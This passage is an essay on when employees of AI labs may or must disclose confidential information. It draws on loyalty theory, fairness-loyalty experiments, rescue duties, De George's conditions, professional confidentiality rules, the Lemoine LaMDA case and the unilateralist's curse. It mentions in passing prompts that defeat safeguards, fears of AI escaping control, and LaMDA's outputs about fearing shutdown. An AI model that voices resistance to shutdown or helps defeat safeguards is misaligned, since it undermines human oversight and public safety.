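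If Duska is right, the whistleblower has no conflict of loyalties. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, he thought her real conflict was between her duty to a society that her company is harming and her duty to herself, since she can expect reprisals.

Corvino replies that Duska's argument fails whether the phrase about self-sacrifice is read narrowly or broadly. If it covers only relationships in which people give with no thought of return, the first premise is false, because friends owe each other loyalty even though each hopes for company and help. If it covers any relationship that sometimes calls for an unrewarded sacrifice, the second premise is false, because jobs regularly call for one, such as when someone stays late to fix a colleague's mistake. Corvino still agrees with Duska that loyalty doesn't conflict with a duty to blow the whistle.

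In *Employee Loyalty*, Hajdin (2005) considers three more versions of Duska's argument, based on employers' failure to return loyalty, the commercial character of employment, and people's taking jobs as a means to something else. Hajdin concludes that none of them works, but adds that this doesn't show that employees owe loyalty, because the burden of proof is on those who say they do. This seems right, because someone who tells an insider to keep quiet out of loyalty is asking her to favour one group over everyone else, and ought to explain what entitles the group to that.

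Hajdin also argues that companies with publicly traded stock can change so radically that loyalty to them must be limited. For example, any loyalty Sofia Liguori formed when she joined Google DeepMind was to a laboratory whose parent company still ruled out work on weapons.

### Whistleblowing as an act of loyalty

In *Whistleblowing and employee loyalty*, Larmer (1992) regards whistleblowing as "entirely compatible with employee loyalty". He rejects both the view that loyalty is irrelevant and the view that it conflicts with the public interest. The usual argument for this compatibility is that a loyal employee serves her employer's good, doing wrong is bad for the employer, at least morally, and whistleblowing helps to stop it. The whistleblower therefore does what a loyal employee should, much like a friend who takes away a drunk driver's keys.

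Each step is open to doubt. Loyalty normally means serving someone's interests more or less as they see them, and few companies think press exposure serves theirs. It is also unclear what a company's moral good is. The drunk driver survives and may be grateful, but a disclosure could bankrupt a lab, and it would be odd to say the lab was better off for it. Some disclosures also don't stop anything.

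Even when all three steps hold, they don't explain why the whistleblower was right. If an insider could prevent many deaths only by ruining her employer, she should presumably do it, but the reason would have very little to do with the employer's moral good.

The argument works better for reports inside the company. *Reconceptualising Whistleblowing in a Complex World* describes a common view that reporting inside is loyal and reporting outside is disloyal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less strict. It compares the loyal critic to a loyal opposition in politics, which may object loudly, but only in ways compatible with the good of the thing it opposes. If that fails, the critic may conclude that the organisation has forfeited its claim to loyalty and leave, or do something stronger. When Ruth, the safety tester from the earlier example, tells her managers that a safeguard is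 failing, she is being loyal on almost any account. If they refuse to act and she goes to a newspaper, she would do better to say that they have forfeited her loyalty, or that something more important overrides it, than to say that she is doing the company a kindness.

### The company, its leaders, colleagues and the mission

People who accuse an insider of disloyalty often don't say what the insider was disloyal to. The encyclopedia notes that subjects of bad monarchs learned to distinguish loyalty to the kingship from loyalty to the king, partly to avoid charges of treason. An employee of an AI lab can be loyal to at least four things: the company, its leaders, colleagues, and the company's stated mission.

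Loyalty to a company and its people conflicted publicly with loyalty to its mission at OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. The letter alleged that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". The board could claim loyalty to the mission, while the staff may have been loyal to Altman, to one another or to the company as they knew it, though many also had equity at stake.

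Leaders have the weakest claim of the four, because they hold their authority on behalf of the company. An insider who harms the company to protect an executive from embarrassment is not being a loyal employee. Loyalty to the mission has more defenders. *Whistle Blowing and Rational Loyalty* (Vandekerckhove and Commers, 2004) argues for "rational loyalty", which is owed to an organisation's explicit mission statement, goals, values and code of conduct, and not to its physical existence. On this view, an employee who exposes managers for departing from the mission is being loyal, and the organisation has a duty in return to set up proper ways of blowing the whistle.

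*Rational loyalty and whistleblowing*, which draws on interviews with 18 South African whistleblowers, similarly concludes that whistleblowing can correct wrongdoing without serious harm to everyone involved only if organisations come to think of loyalty in this way. The interviews are good evidence of how badly employers treated these people, but weaker evidence that a new idea of loyalty would have changed the employers' behaviour.

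Some philosophers say that we can be loyal only to people or groups, so commitment to a mission or principle is integrity rather than loyalty. The dispute is partly about words, but it also affects what an insider owes the lab. She would owe the lab loyalty, whereas integrity is her own reason for acting, and her colleagues may not see acting on it as a service to them.

A more practical difficulty is that any dissenter can claim to be loyal to the mission. Imagine two employees of a lab with a mission like OpenAI's, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. One leaks test results because she thinks a model is too dangerous to release. The other leaks the release schedule because he thinks people will die if the lab delays a model that could help doctors. Both are sincere, and the mission statement doesn't settle which of them is right. Wechsler (2013),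 in *Loyalty, Fairness, and Whistleblowing*, raised the same problem with calling whistleblowing a "larger loyalty" to the greater good, since somebody first has to determine what the greater good is.

The claim is much stronger if the lab has made a specific commitment. When Google's AI principles still ruled out weapons, an employee who found a secret weapons contract could have shown that it broke the principle. Others could have seen the discrepancy without sharing her view of what benefits humanity.

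But Google had removed that principle before it signed its Pentagon contract. If employees owe loyalty to the explicit text, as Vandekerckhove and Commers propose, Liguori could no longer appeal to the commitment on weapons. A company could then make an employee's dissent disloyal by editing a web page, which seems a serious fault in the theory. She might answer that she was loyal to the earlier text, but then she would be using her own judgement, not the company's current statement, to decide which version counts.

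An employee accused of betraying her lab can fairly reject the charge if she can show a specific way the lab has departed from its mission. She still needs a reason to tell outsiders, such as a danger to them, because a lab can fall short of its mission in many ways that don't concern them.

### Experiments on fairness and loyalty

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five online studies of whether people who put loyalty first are less willing to report wrongdoing. In the first, 83 people answered questions about how they valued fairness and loyalty. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. Those who favoured fairness over loyalty were more willing to report.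 The correlation was 0.28, so the preference accounted for about 8 percent of the variation between people. Scores for fairness or loyalty alone did not predict the answers, which suggests that willingness to report depends on how people rank the two.

Waytz and colleagues next tried to change the ranking by randomly assigning 142 people to write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale of willingness to report, the fairness group averaged 4.98 and the loyalty group 4.47, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. In a repeat with 151 people, the difference was 0.36 standard deviations. The groups differed mostly in their willingness to report people close to them. In the 142-person experiment, willingness to report a relative averaged 4.44 in the fairness group and 3.56 in the loyalty group, but the groups hardly differed in their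 willingness to report strangers.

In another study, 135 people recalled an occasion when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported rated fairness 8.0 out of 10 as a reason and loyalty 4.7, while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty 7.6 and fairness 4.5. People may remember their motives as simpler than they were. In the last study, which came closest to actual reporting, 157 online workers wrote about either fairness or loyalty among fellow workers. They then saw a sloppy piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant, and said whether the researchers should block that person and whether the person had broken any rules. Those who had written about fairness scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on these two questions. But the previous participant was invented, one of the two questions was only about whether rules had been broken, and nobody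 risked a job by answering.

Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, studied people who did have jobs to lose. From a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, they compared two groups who had seen wrongdoing in the past year: 1,764 who reported it to someone able to act, and 1,312 who reported it to nobody. Each extra point of concern for others, on a five-point scale, was associated with 32 percent higher odds of having reported. Each extra point of concern about loyalty, on a four-point scale, was associated with 12 percent lower odds, though this link became marginal after controlling for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was.

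These employees described their values after they had decided, so some may have given answers that fitted what they had done. The loyalty questions also covered getting someone into trouble and damaging relationships with co-workers, which a person could worry about without being especially loyal. In a follow-up, 150 workers described their values first and showed the same pattern, but only for imagined reports.

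Federal offices are also very different from AI labs. About 60 percent of the wrongdoing was waste, and only 4 percent was a danger to public health or safety. Loyalty doesn't always discourage reporting. Dungan and colleagues cite another experiment in which reminding people of loyalty to their group made them more willing to report unethical behaviour, as Larmer might have expected. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) found that the decision to report depends on how abstractly people think about the situation, and suggest that drawing attention to the larger groups people belong to could make reporting easier.

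None of these studies establishes what an insider ought to do. The researchers measured how willing people were to report, not whether the reports were justified, so people who value fairness may raise more false alarms as well as more good ones. In a New York Times article about the research, Waytz and colleagues said that a five-minute writing task won't make government contractors leak secrets. Still, the task did shift people's answers, so an insider who has spent the week reading colleagues' resignation letters might reasonably wait a few days before trusting her own judgment about whether to report.

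### What disclosure costs colleagues

Duska's argument was about companies and doesn't extend to colleagues, who are people and often help one another without reward. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, note that employees are commonly thought to owe loyalty to their colleagues as well as to the organisation, and that a disclosure can be disloyal to colleagues who would not have approved of it.

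Suppose Ruth's colleague Tom wrote in the team's chat that he had rushed the failing safeguard and was embarrassed by it. If Ruth gives the conversation to a journalist, Tom becomes known as the engineer who knew about the failure. He may lose his job over one message from a long argument in which he was on Ruth's side. The next time he has a doubt, he may mention it only in person or keep it to himself. Managers may also limit who can see test results, so that the next tester in Ruth's position never learns of a failure.

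This matters more for safety work than for most jobs, because the work depends on people admitting that they don't understand something or that their own fix may not hold. If they stop writing such things down, the lab is more likely to miss a danger, and a later investigator will find less evidence of it.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar similarly argues, in the case of government leaks, that no collective enterprise can achieve its aims without loyalty among its members. Kumar and Santoro reply that the existence of malicious leaks doesn't make every leak unjustified. Some evidence supports them. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) review experiments in which group members became more cooperative and less selfish when they could report one another. They also describe studies in which people who had behaved badly turned on those who objected, so reporting can damage harmony even when the reporter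 is right. Colleagues can probably accept that someone might reveal a serious danger, but they would find it much harder to speak freely if any careless remark might end up in a newspaper.

A company's argument that disclosures discourage open internal debate is weaker where managers have already shut down a discussion, as one did when Liguori wanted to raise Google's contract with Israel.

Executives who speak for a lab have a weaker claim to confidentiality than Tom, because the public relies on what they say in interviews, while Tom has told the public nothing. The Anthropic executives whose private fears Jacob Coxon described may still deserve some discretion from their colleagues.

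Ruth can often protect Tom and still give her warning. She can release the failure rate without the chat, or ask him before she quotes him. The choice is harder when the chat is her only proof that the managers knew. Outsiders need to know that the safeguard fails so they can protect themselves, but proof that the managers knew is mainly useful for assigning blame. That can usually wait for an investigator who can keep Tom's name out of the papers.

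## The duty to warn of serious danger

A weak promise or a forfeited loyalty can leave Ruth free to tell outsiders about the failing safeguard, but neither gives her a duty to. If she has one, it comes from the danger other people face. The usual argument for this duty compares an insider to a passer-by who could save someone from drowning.

### The argument from rescue

Most people accept that you must save a life if you can do it at little cost to yourself. Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, bases a duty to disclose on this "Good Samaritan" principle. Bellaby writes about intelligence agencies, but the argument carries over to an AI lab and has five premises:

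1. Grave harm threatens people outside the lab.
2. The insider knows something about it that they don't.
3. A warning could help to prevent or reduce it.
4. The insider can bear the cost of giving the warning.
5. Nobody better placed will give it.

If all five are true, the insider ought to give the warning.

A harm doesn't have to be certain to be serious. If you see a stranger about to eat a mushroom with a one-in-ten chance of being deadly, you should say something. Ruth's worry is specific, because she has measured how often one safeguard fails. Other insiders fear that AI will escape human control and kill everyone, which would be far worse but is much harder to establish.

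Insiders often know things that outsiders can't find out, such as Ruth's failure rate. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that whistleblowing may suit AI because the systems are opaque and trade secrecy and copyright can obstruct disclosure. The fear of losing control of AI is less clearly inside knowledge, since researchers have argued about it in public for years.

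A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Learning that a chatbot has a weak safeguard won't help most people protect themselves from a pathogen, and the news might help an attacker. But a regulator could press for a delay, and another lab could check its own model for the same fault. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that models from different developers may share a vulnerability, and recommends sending outside risk assessments to everyone who may need to act, not just to the model's developer. So Ruth's duty, if she has one, may be to warn a few well-chosen people rather than the whole public.

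Insiders who warn of danger often suffer serious consequences. Bellaby cites two surveys in which 69 percent of whistleblowers said that their employers had fired them or forced them to retire, though people who suffered may be easier to find for such surveys. Even a duty to perform easy rescues can become a heavy burden if enough people need rescuing, as BMJ's *Rescuing the Duty to Rescue* (2014) notes. That is less of a problem for Ruth, who is unlikely to discover dangerous secrets often. The philosopher Richard De George, whom Bellaby quotes, thinks it plausible that we must "prevent great harm to a great many others, even at considerable expense to ourselves". Bellaby is a little more lenient, and holds that insiders who would suffer severely have a right to disclose but no duty to, unless the harm to be prevented is extreme.

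Someone is nearly always better placed to act than Ruth, because her managers could delay the release. Bellaby thinks that senior people have a stronger obligation, since they see more of what the organisation does and have more power over it. But Ruth can't rely on her managers to give a warning they have already decided not to give. The premise is harder to judge when 20 testers of equal rank have seen the same result and each could leave the warning to the others.

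Some philosophers distrust the comparison with drowning. *Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics* argues that rescue cases are persuasive largely because people picture them as random, unavoidable events between individuals, in which context doesn't matter. A dangerous model doesn't fit that picture, because a company decides to build it and then to release it.

This criticism seems right, but it doesn't clearly weaken the insider's duty. Since such dangers are foreseeable, governments and companies ought to set up ways of handling them that don't depend on one brave employee. Until they do, an insider who helped to create the danger still has more responsibility than a passer-by. Bellaby argues similarly that intelligence officers have a more specific duty than a Good Samaritan when their agency is the source of the harm, because the agency exists to protect the public. AI companies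 have taken on less responsibility for the public than a state has, though the comparison is stronger for a company that says it works for the benefit of all humanity.

### De George's conditions

De George proposed the best-known test for going public while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. He called the test a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. The table uses the wording that Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions* and applies the test to Ruth.

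| Condition | What it is needed for | Ruth's position |
|---|---|---|
| The product will do serious and considerable harm | Permission to go public | Probable, if the model would really help an attacker |
| The employee has told her superiors | Permission | Met |
| She has exhausted the internal channels, including the board of directors | Permission | Not met yet |
| She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer | Obligation, if she also has permission | Met for the failure rate, doubtful for the harm |
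| She has strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm | Obligation, if she also has permission | Probably not met |

Ruth therefore may not go public yet, and even after she has written to the board she may have no duty to.

Exhausting the internal channels can take years. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, describes how Jeff Morris found that financial planners at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia were giving elderly customers harmful advice. Morris spent five years trying to get the bank and the regulator to deal with it before he went to the media in 2013, but Ruth has only a month. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a less strict version of the condition, under which she need only use as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. This seems better suited to AI, where a company can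 release a model within weeks of testing it.

Labs may well have an internal channel for employees to try first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that lets Microsoft employees report concerns about the company's AI safety framework, anonymously if they wish, and protects them from retaliation. Ruth should use such a channel if she has one. But if the reports go to the same managers who turned her down, she has little reason to wait for them to refuse again.

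Requiring strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm is too strict when the danger is very large. Suppose a release carries a 10 percent chance of killing a million people, and a public warning would halve that chance. An insider can't show that her warning will prevent any deaths, since there would probably be none even without it. Yet on average she would save 50,000 lives, and it would be odd to say she had no duty to warn because she couldn't promise success. TU Delft's version requires only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable burden. Even this is somewhat too demanding, because a warning that halves a danger would still often fail.

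De George treats all five conditions as necessary for an obligation to go public, so under his test an insider who can't meet the last one never has to, however great the danger. Michael Davis, his best-known critic, thinks an insider's own part in the wrongdoing matters more than her power to prevent harm.

### Professions that let danger override confidentiality

Therapists and lawyers depend on confidentiality far more than AI labs do, and both professions have had to decide when a danger justifies breaking it.

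In 1969 a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had refused to date him. The psychologist believed him and contacted the police, who detained the student and then let him go. Tarasoff was away for the summer. He murdered her after she came back, and her family sued the university and the psychologist.

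According to Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits*, the California Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that a therapist must warn a specific person if a patient is likely to seriously hurt them. Therapists protested that they can seldom predict what a patient will do. In 1976 the court replaced the duty to warn with a broader and vaguer duty to protect, which a therapist might satisfy by telling the police. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the court wrote. A 2004 case extended the duty to threats a therapist hears about from a patient's father, and therapists objected that they couldn't tell which of these reports were true.

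Minnesota State draws a general rule that professionals may break a confidence if the harm is major and the threat is credible, clear and so imminent that they have little time to look for an alternative. It also criticises later laws that force professionals to report threats that are not credible, clear or imminent.

Lawyers have a broader exception. The American Bar Association's model rule lets them reveal a client's secrets to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". *Disclosing the Danger* (Flatt, 2020) reports that twelve states require lawyers to disclose in such cases, 37 permit it, and Massachusetts mixes the two. In seven of the twelve, the requirement applies only when the harm would come from a crime or fraud, so it would not cover a dangerous but legal act.

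Until 2002, the American Bar Association's model rule let lawyers reveal a client's confidences only to prevent crimes that threatened imminent death or injury. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers competing obligations* gives the example of a lawyer whose client has spilled plutonium and will do nothing about it. The plutonium will eventually reach the groundwater and poison people, but because this may take years, the old rule required the lawyer to keep quiet. The association then removed the word "imminent" from the rule.

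North Dakota requires lawyers to disclose confidential information when serious harm is reasonably certain. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) explains that harm is reasonably certain if it is imminent, or if there is a present and substantial threat that someone will suffer it later unless the lawyer acts. A lawyer who learns that a client has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water must tell the authorities if people who drink the water are at substantial risk of serious disease. Where practicable, the lawyer should first try to persuade the client to put things right, and should then reveal no more than necessary.

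Codes for engineers put the safety of the public first. *Whistle-blowing and morality* reports that authors typically rank this duty above the duty to the employer and conclude that whistleblowing is mandatory. It quotes a textbook by Martin and Schinzinger, according to which whistleblowing is required whenever it is permitted. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, is more cautious. It obliges members to report signs of risk and says they may have to blow the whistle if leaders don't act, but warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful".

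The most useful comparison for an insider is with therapists and lawyers. Patients tell therapists the most private details of their lives, and Minnesota State sees no strong reason to think organisations have as much right to secrecy as individuals have to privacy. If a therapist may break a patient's confidence to save a life, a company's claim to its testers' silence can hardly be absolute.

### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

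The Berkeley psychologist knew the name of the person in danger, while Ruth doesn't know whom an attacker might infect, or whether there will be an attacker. But the lawyer in North Dakota doesn't know which residents will fall ill either, so anyone who accepts the toxic-water example must accept that a duty to warn doesn't require a named victim. Flatt argues that the lawyers' exception could even cover greenhouse gas emissions, since the rule doesn't require a traceable victim or an immediate death, though no state's supreme court had applied it that way when Flatt wrote.

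AI researchers also have no licence. A state licenses therapists and lawyers, trains them in when to keep secrets, and can discipline them for getting it wrong. Some duties do depend on this kind of role. BMJ describes a professional duty to rescue that is greater for certain medical staff than for ordinary people. A lifeguard must likewise swim out in conditions where no one else on the beach would have to.

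Anyone on the beach who sees a swimmer in trouble ought to shout. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991) argues, in reply to De George, that engineers in large organisations have the same ethical responsibilities as any other employee in a relevant position. This seems right about warnings, because the duty to warn depends on what a person knows and whom she can reach.

The lack of a profession also leaves Ruth with nobody obvious to ask for advice. North Dakota's rule lets lawyers reveal confidential information to get legal advice about their own duties. A lab's NDA may contain no such exception, so an employee might have to break it to ask an outsider whether she should.

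A much more serious difference is that people disagree about the forecasts for AI. The lawyer knows that plutonium in drinking water kills people, and nobody disputes it. Researchers who have read the same papers on AI disagree about whether it could kill everyone, and they have no earlier catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate the risk. Even therapists, who had seen violent patients before, told the court that they couldn't predict violence well.

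In *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010) accept that there may be a moral duty to blow the whistle, but argue that the law shouldn't enforce it. Such a law would have to specify who should know what, minimise the risk to whistleblowers and deal adequately with mistaken concerns, which they think it can't do. Mistakes are a problem for the moral duty too, because if every frightened employee had to disclose, there would be many warnings about things that never happen, and people would soon stop listening.

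### How much evidence an insider needs

An insider who warns of a danger usually makes one claim about what is already true and another about what will happen. The lawyer in the toxic-water example can be sure the waste is in the water, but not that any particular person will get ill. Ruth can be sure the safeguard failed in 30 of 100 attempts, but not that anyone will use the model to make a pathogen.

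She should have strong evidence for the first claim, because outsiders will rely on her word and most can't repeat the test. Similarly, Texas lawyers have to disclose only if they have information "clearly establishing" that a client is likely to commit a crime or fraud likely to kill or badly injure someone. The forecast of harm can be far from certain, and a worse harm justifies a warning at a lower probability.

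The amount of evidence an employee needs also depends on whom she tells. A suspicion is a good reason to talk to a colleague, who may know why the test was misleading, but not to call a newspaper. Bellaby recommends that people prefer the form of disclosure least likely to do harm when the balance of harm and benefit is unclear. An insider with documents but no proof that anyone will be hurt would do better to take them to an official who can investigate.

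Suppose Ruth's colleague Daniel thinks, based on published research, that AI will probably escape human control within ten years, and many scientists outside the labs agree. His forecast isn't inside knowledge, even though he is an insider, because the people in danger can read the same research. He may have good reason to repeat the forecast in public, but it gives him no reason to reveal anything confidential. If he bases it partly on an unpublished experiment, only the experiment is inside knowledge.

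Daniel might fairly reply that the public doesn't know how many people at the lab agree with him. People who assume that a technology's builders think it is safe learn something when they hear otherwise, which is presumably why Jacob Coxon wanted the public to know what his former colleagues at Anthropic believe. But their beliefs are good evidence about AI only to the extent that they can forecast it well, and if the same three papers persuaded a hundred of them, their beliefs are not all independent evidence.

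Agreement among experts makes Daniel's warning more credible, but it may also weaken the rescue argument for his speaking out, because plenty of other people are already giving the same warning. Ruth's result is less frightening than Daniel's forecast, but she may be the only person willing to report it.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, shows what can go wrong when a sincere person has weak evidence. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, for hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings.

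In April 2022 Lemoine sent executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?". Senior staff looked into his claims and rejected them. He then tried to find a lawyer to represent LaMDA and contacted the staff of a congressional committee. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaching confidentiality. The Washington Post ran his story a few days later, and he published a transcript of his conversations with the system. Google dismissed him in July and called his claims "wholly unfounded".

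Few people doubt that Lemoine was sincere, and he lost his job over the episode. He had also taken his concern to senior people in the company, though not to the board. But his evidence was weak. In the transcript, LaMDA produced sentences about being afraid of being switched off. Developers had trained it on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often describe their fears, so it would probably have produced such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine had also asked leading questions and combined several sessions into one transcript. He later wrote that his belief rested on his religious views and that no scientific framework existed for settling the question.

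A person who wants to break a confidence needs evidence that favours the claim, and it isn't enough that nobody can refute it. Lemoine was right that there was no accepted test for sentience, so Google couldn't prove him wrong. But the transcript gave an impartial observer no good reason to change their view much. On De George's test, he had no duty to disclose.

It is harder to say whether the test gives Lemoine permission. In the wording Lee quotes, an employee may go public if the product *will* do serious harm, and needs documented evidence only for an obligation to do so. Lemoine's permission would then depend on whether LaMDA could suffer, which nobody knew. Someone as convinced as he was would easily have thought the condition was met. Novakovic requires documented evidence even for permission, and Lemoine's case is a good reason to prefer that version.

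He could have warned the public without revealing secrets by publicly asking Google to let outside scientists study whether its systems have feelings. That would have been a reasonable request. Publishing the transcript drew far more attention to the question, but it also made it easy for companies to compare the next engineer who said something alarming to him.

Many people at Google besides Lemoine could use LaMDA. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to about 200 of them that it was sentient, and nobody replied. If one of them had tried to talk him out of publishing, he would still have published unless they convinced him.

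### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study situations in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. They show that if each member acts on her own judgement of the common good, the group will take that action too often. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose 20 employees have seen a confidential test result, and publishing it would in fact do more harm than good. Each considers the question independently and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to disclose. The chance that any one of them stays silent is 0.95, and the chance that all 20 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one discloses is therefore

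1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

If 20 people decide separately whether to publish a result, and each has a one in 20 chance of wrongly publishing it, at least one of them probably will, even if nobody in the group is selfish or careless. The others can't take the result back once it is published.

The paper's general model explains where the 5 percent might come from. Each person's estimate of the value of disclosing is the true value plus a random error, and she discloses if her estimate is above zero. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly disclosing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the harm from disclosure equals the typical error (one standard deviation), *p* is about 16 percent, and with four people the chance of disclosure is about 50 percent. The average of many such estimates would probably be close to the true value, but whether anyone discloses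 depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high.

The paper compares this to an auction won by the person who most overestimates the item's value. It also notes that until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the magazine the Progressive pieced the mechanism together and printed it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was harming democracy. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether publishing it was a mistake.

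An insider can try to avoid the curse by talking to the others first. Outsiders often can't do this without spreading the secret, but Ruth's fellow testers already know the result. If she can't talk to them, she can ask what she would believe if she knew that she was the most eager of them to disclose. In the paper's model, one person acting alone should disclose whenever her estimate of the value of disclosing is above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four people, at least 1. Few people can put a number on such an estimate, but they can still demand a better reason to disclose when more people share the secret.

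Bostrom and colleagues also suggest leaving the decision to the group while keeping your own opinion, or "comply in action, defy in thought". An insider might do this by following an existing law or custom, or by imagining a vote among everyone able to disclose the information and doing what the majority would probably choose.

They acknowledge that this advice would have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that people may remember the leaks that turned out well and forget the others. They add that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know.

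Widening the vote seems right for AI labs, since most of the people whose lives are at stake are outside the labs, and those who think the work is too dangerous may have refused to join. A wider vote wouldn't justify every leak. Many people would vote to be told that Ruth's safeguard fails, but hardly anyone would vote to publish the prompts that defeat it.

A more serious difficulty is that AI company staff may be too reluctant to act alone, which may be a bigger problem than the curse. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their advice makes things worse in groups like this. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives reasons to think AI companies have this problem. Their staff may censor themselves when everyone gains from a release or a higher share price, and may worry about breaching confidentiality agreements even when they talk to an authorised reviewer.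 If 19 of Ruth's colleagues say nothing because they fear for their equity, their silence is not evidence that disclosure would be a mistake.

### When everyone stays silent

Suppose the 20 employees have found something the public needs to know, and one of them ought to speak. If each has a 5 percent chance of speaking, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. A larger group makes a needed warning more likely, just as it makes a harmful leak more likely, but only if employees don't leave the warning to one another. If being in a large group cuts each person's chance of speaking from 5 percent to 2 percent, the chance that nobody speaks rises to about 67 percent.

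Both calculations assume that the employees judge independently, which is unlikely in a lab because they read the same internal reports, answer to the same managers and often own shares in the same company. In the table, each person's chance of disclosing stays at 5 percent and only the relationship between the 20 decisions changes.

| How the 20 decisions are related | Someone discloses when nobody should | Nobody speaks when someone should |
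|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 36% |
| Five teams of four, each deciding as one person | 23% | 77% |
| All 20 deciding as one person | 5% | 95% |
| Exactly one person, drawn by lot, discloses | 100% | 0% |

When colleagues tend to reach the same decision, harmful leaks become rarer and silence about real dangers becomes more common. An insider in a close team, where everyone has heard the same reassurance from the same manager, should therefore worry less about a harmful leak and more about the chance that nobody will say anything. Drawing lots to decide who speaks has the opposite effect, because it guarantees that one person will. This works very well if the group is right that someone should speak, but very badly if it is wrong.

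Talking to colleagues makes decisions less independent, but it can also make them better. If another tester can tell Ruth that the safeguard failed only because she used an old version of the model, she is less likely to make a mistake, and the 5 percent no longer applies. But if the testers just copy whoever speaks first, they will agree without knowing any more than before. So Ruth should ask each of them separately what they make of the result before she shares her own view.

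Ruth should also consider which mistake she could undo. Nobody can take back a published method for getting past a safeguard, but someone who stays silent today can usually speak next week. This favours waiting, but only while the danger can still be prevented. She has a month, which is long enough to talk to the other testers and write to the board. If the board doesn't reply, she will have to decide whether to warn the public before the model is released.

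## Complicity when an employer misleads the public

So far, Ruth's managers have kept quiet about the failing safeguard without saying anything false. Suppose that when they release the model, they announce that it "passed extensive safety testing" and name her team. Ruth now has a reason to speak even if a warning would save no one. People trust the announcement partly because of her work, so by saying nothing she may be helping to deceive them. Philosophers call it complicity when someone contributes to a wrong that others commit and so shares responsibility for it.

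The philosopher Michael Davis thinks the duty to avoid complicity explains whistleblowing better than the duty to prevent harm does.

### Davis's three paradoxes

Davis (1996) argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that the standard theory, essentially De George's test, doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, argued against launching Challenger the next morning because cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Their managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. A presidential commission concluded that a seal in one of the joints had failed (Mellican, 2020). Boisjoly told the commission that senior managers had known about the seal problems.

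Davis calls his first objection the paradox of burden. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle* describes the standard theory, under which whistleblowing is a duty when it can prevent serious harm to others and the whistleblower would lose little. But whistleblowers seldom lose only a little. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly describes how Morton Thiokol secretly cut him off from NASA while telling him how important he was to the redesign of the joints. By July he couldn't face going to work, and he ended up on disability pay at 60 percent of his salary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* describes how Tyler Shultz told a state regulator that his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos, was deceiving people about its products. The company's lawyers pursued Shultz and his family, who had to spend hundreds of thousands of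 dollars. If whistleblowing is not a duty when the whistleblower would lose a lot, neither Boisjoly nor Shultz had a duty to speak up.

The paradox of missing harm is that whistleblowers often expose waste, injustice or deception that does nobody serious harm. An official who reveals that her department rigged a contract may not have saved any lives, but many people would say she was right to speak, and perhaps that she had a duty to.

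The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they report. Boisjoly tried to stop the Challenger launch by arguing with his managers, and he testified only after the crew had died.

Kline (2006) defends the older view in *On complicity theory*. Kline thinks the paradoxes come from misunderstanding that view or misreading its model cases, which include Challenger and the Ford Pinto.

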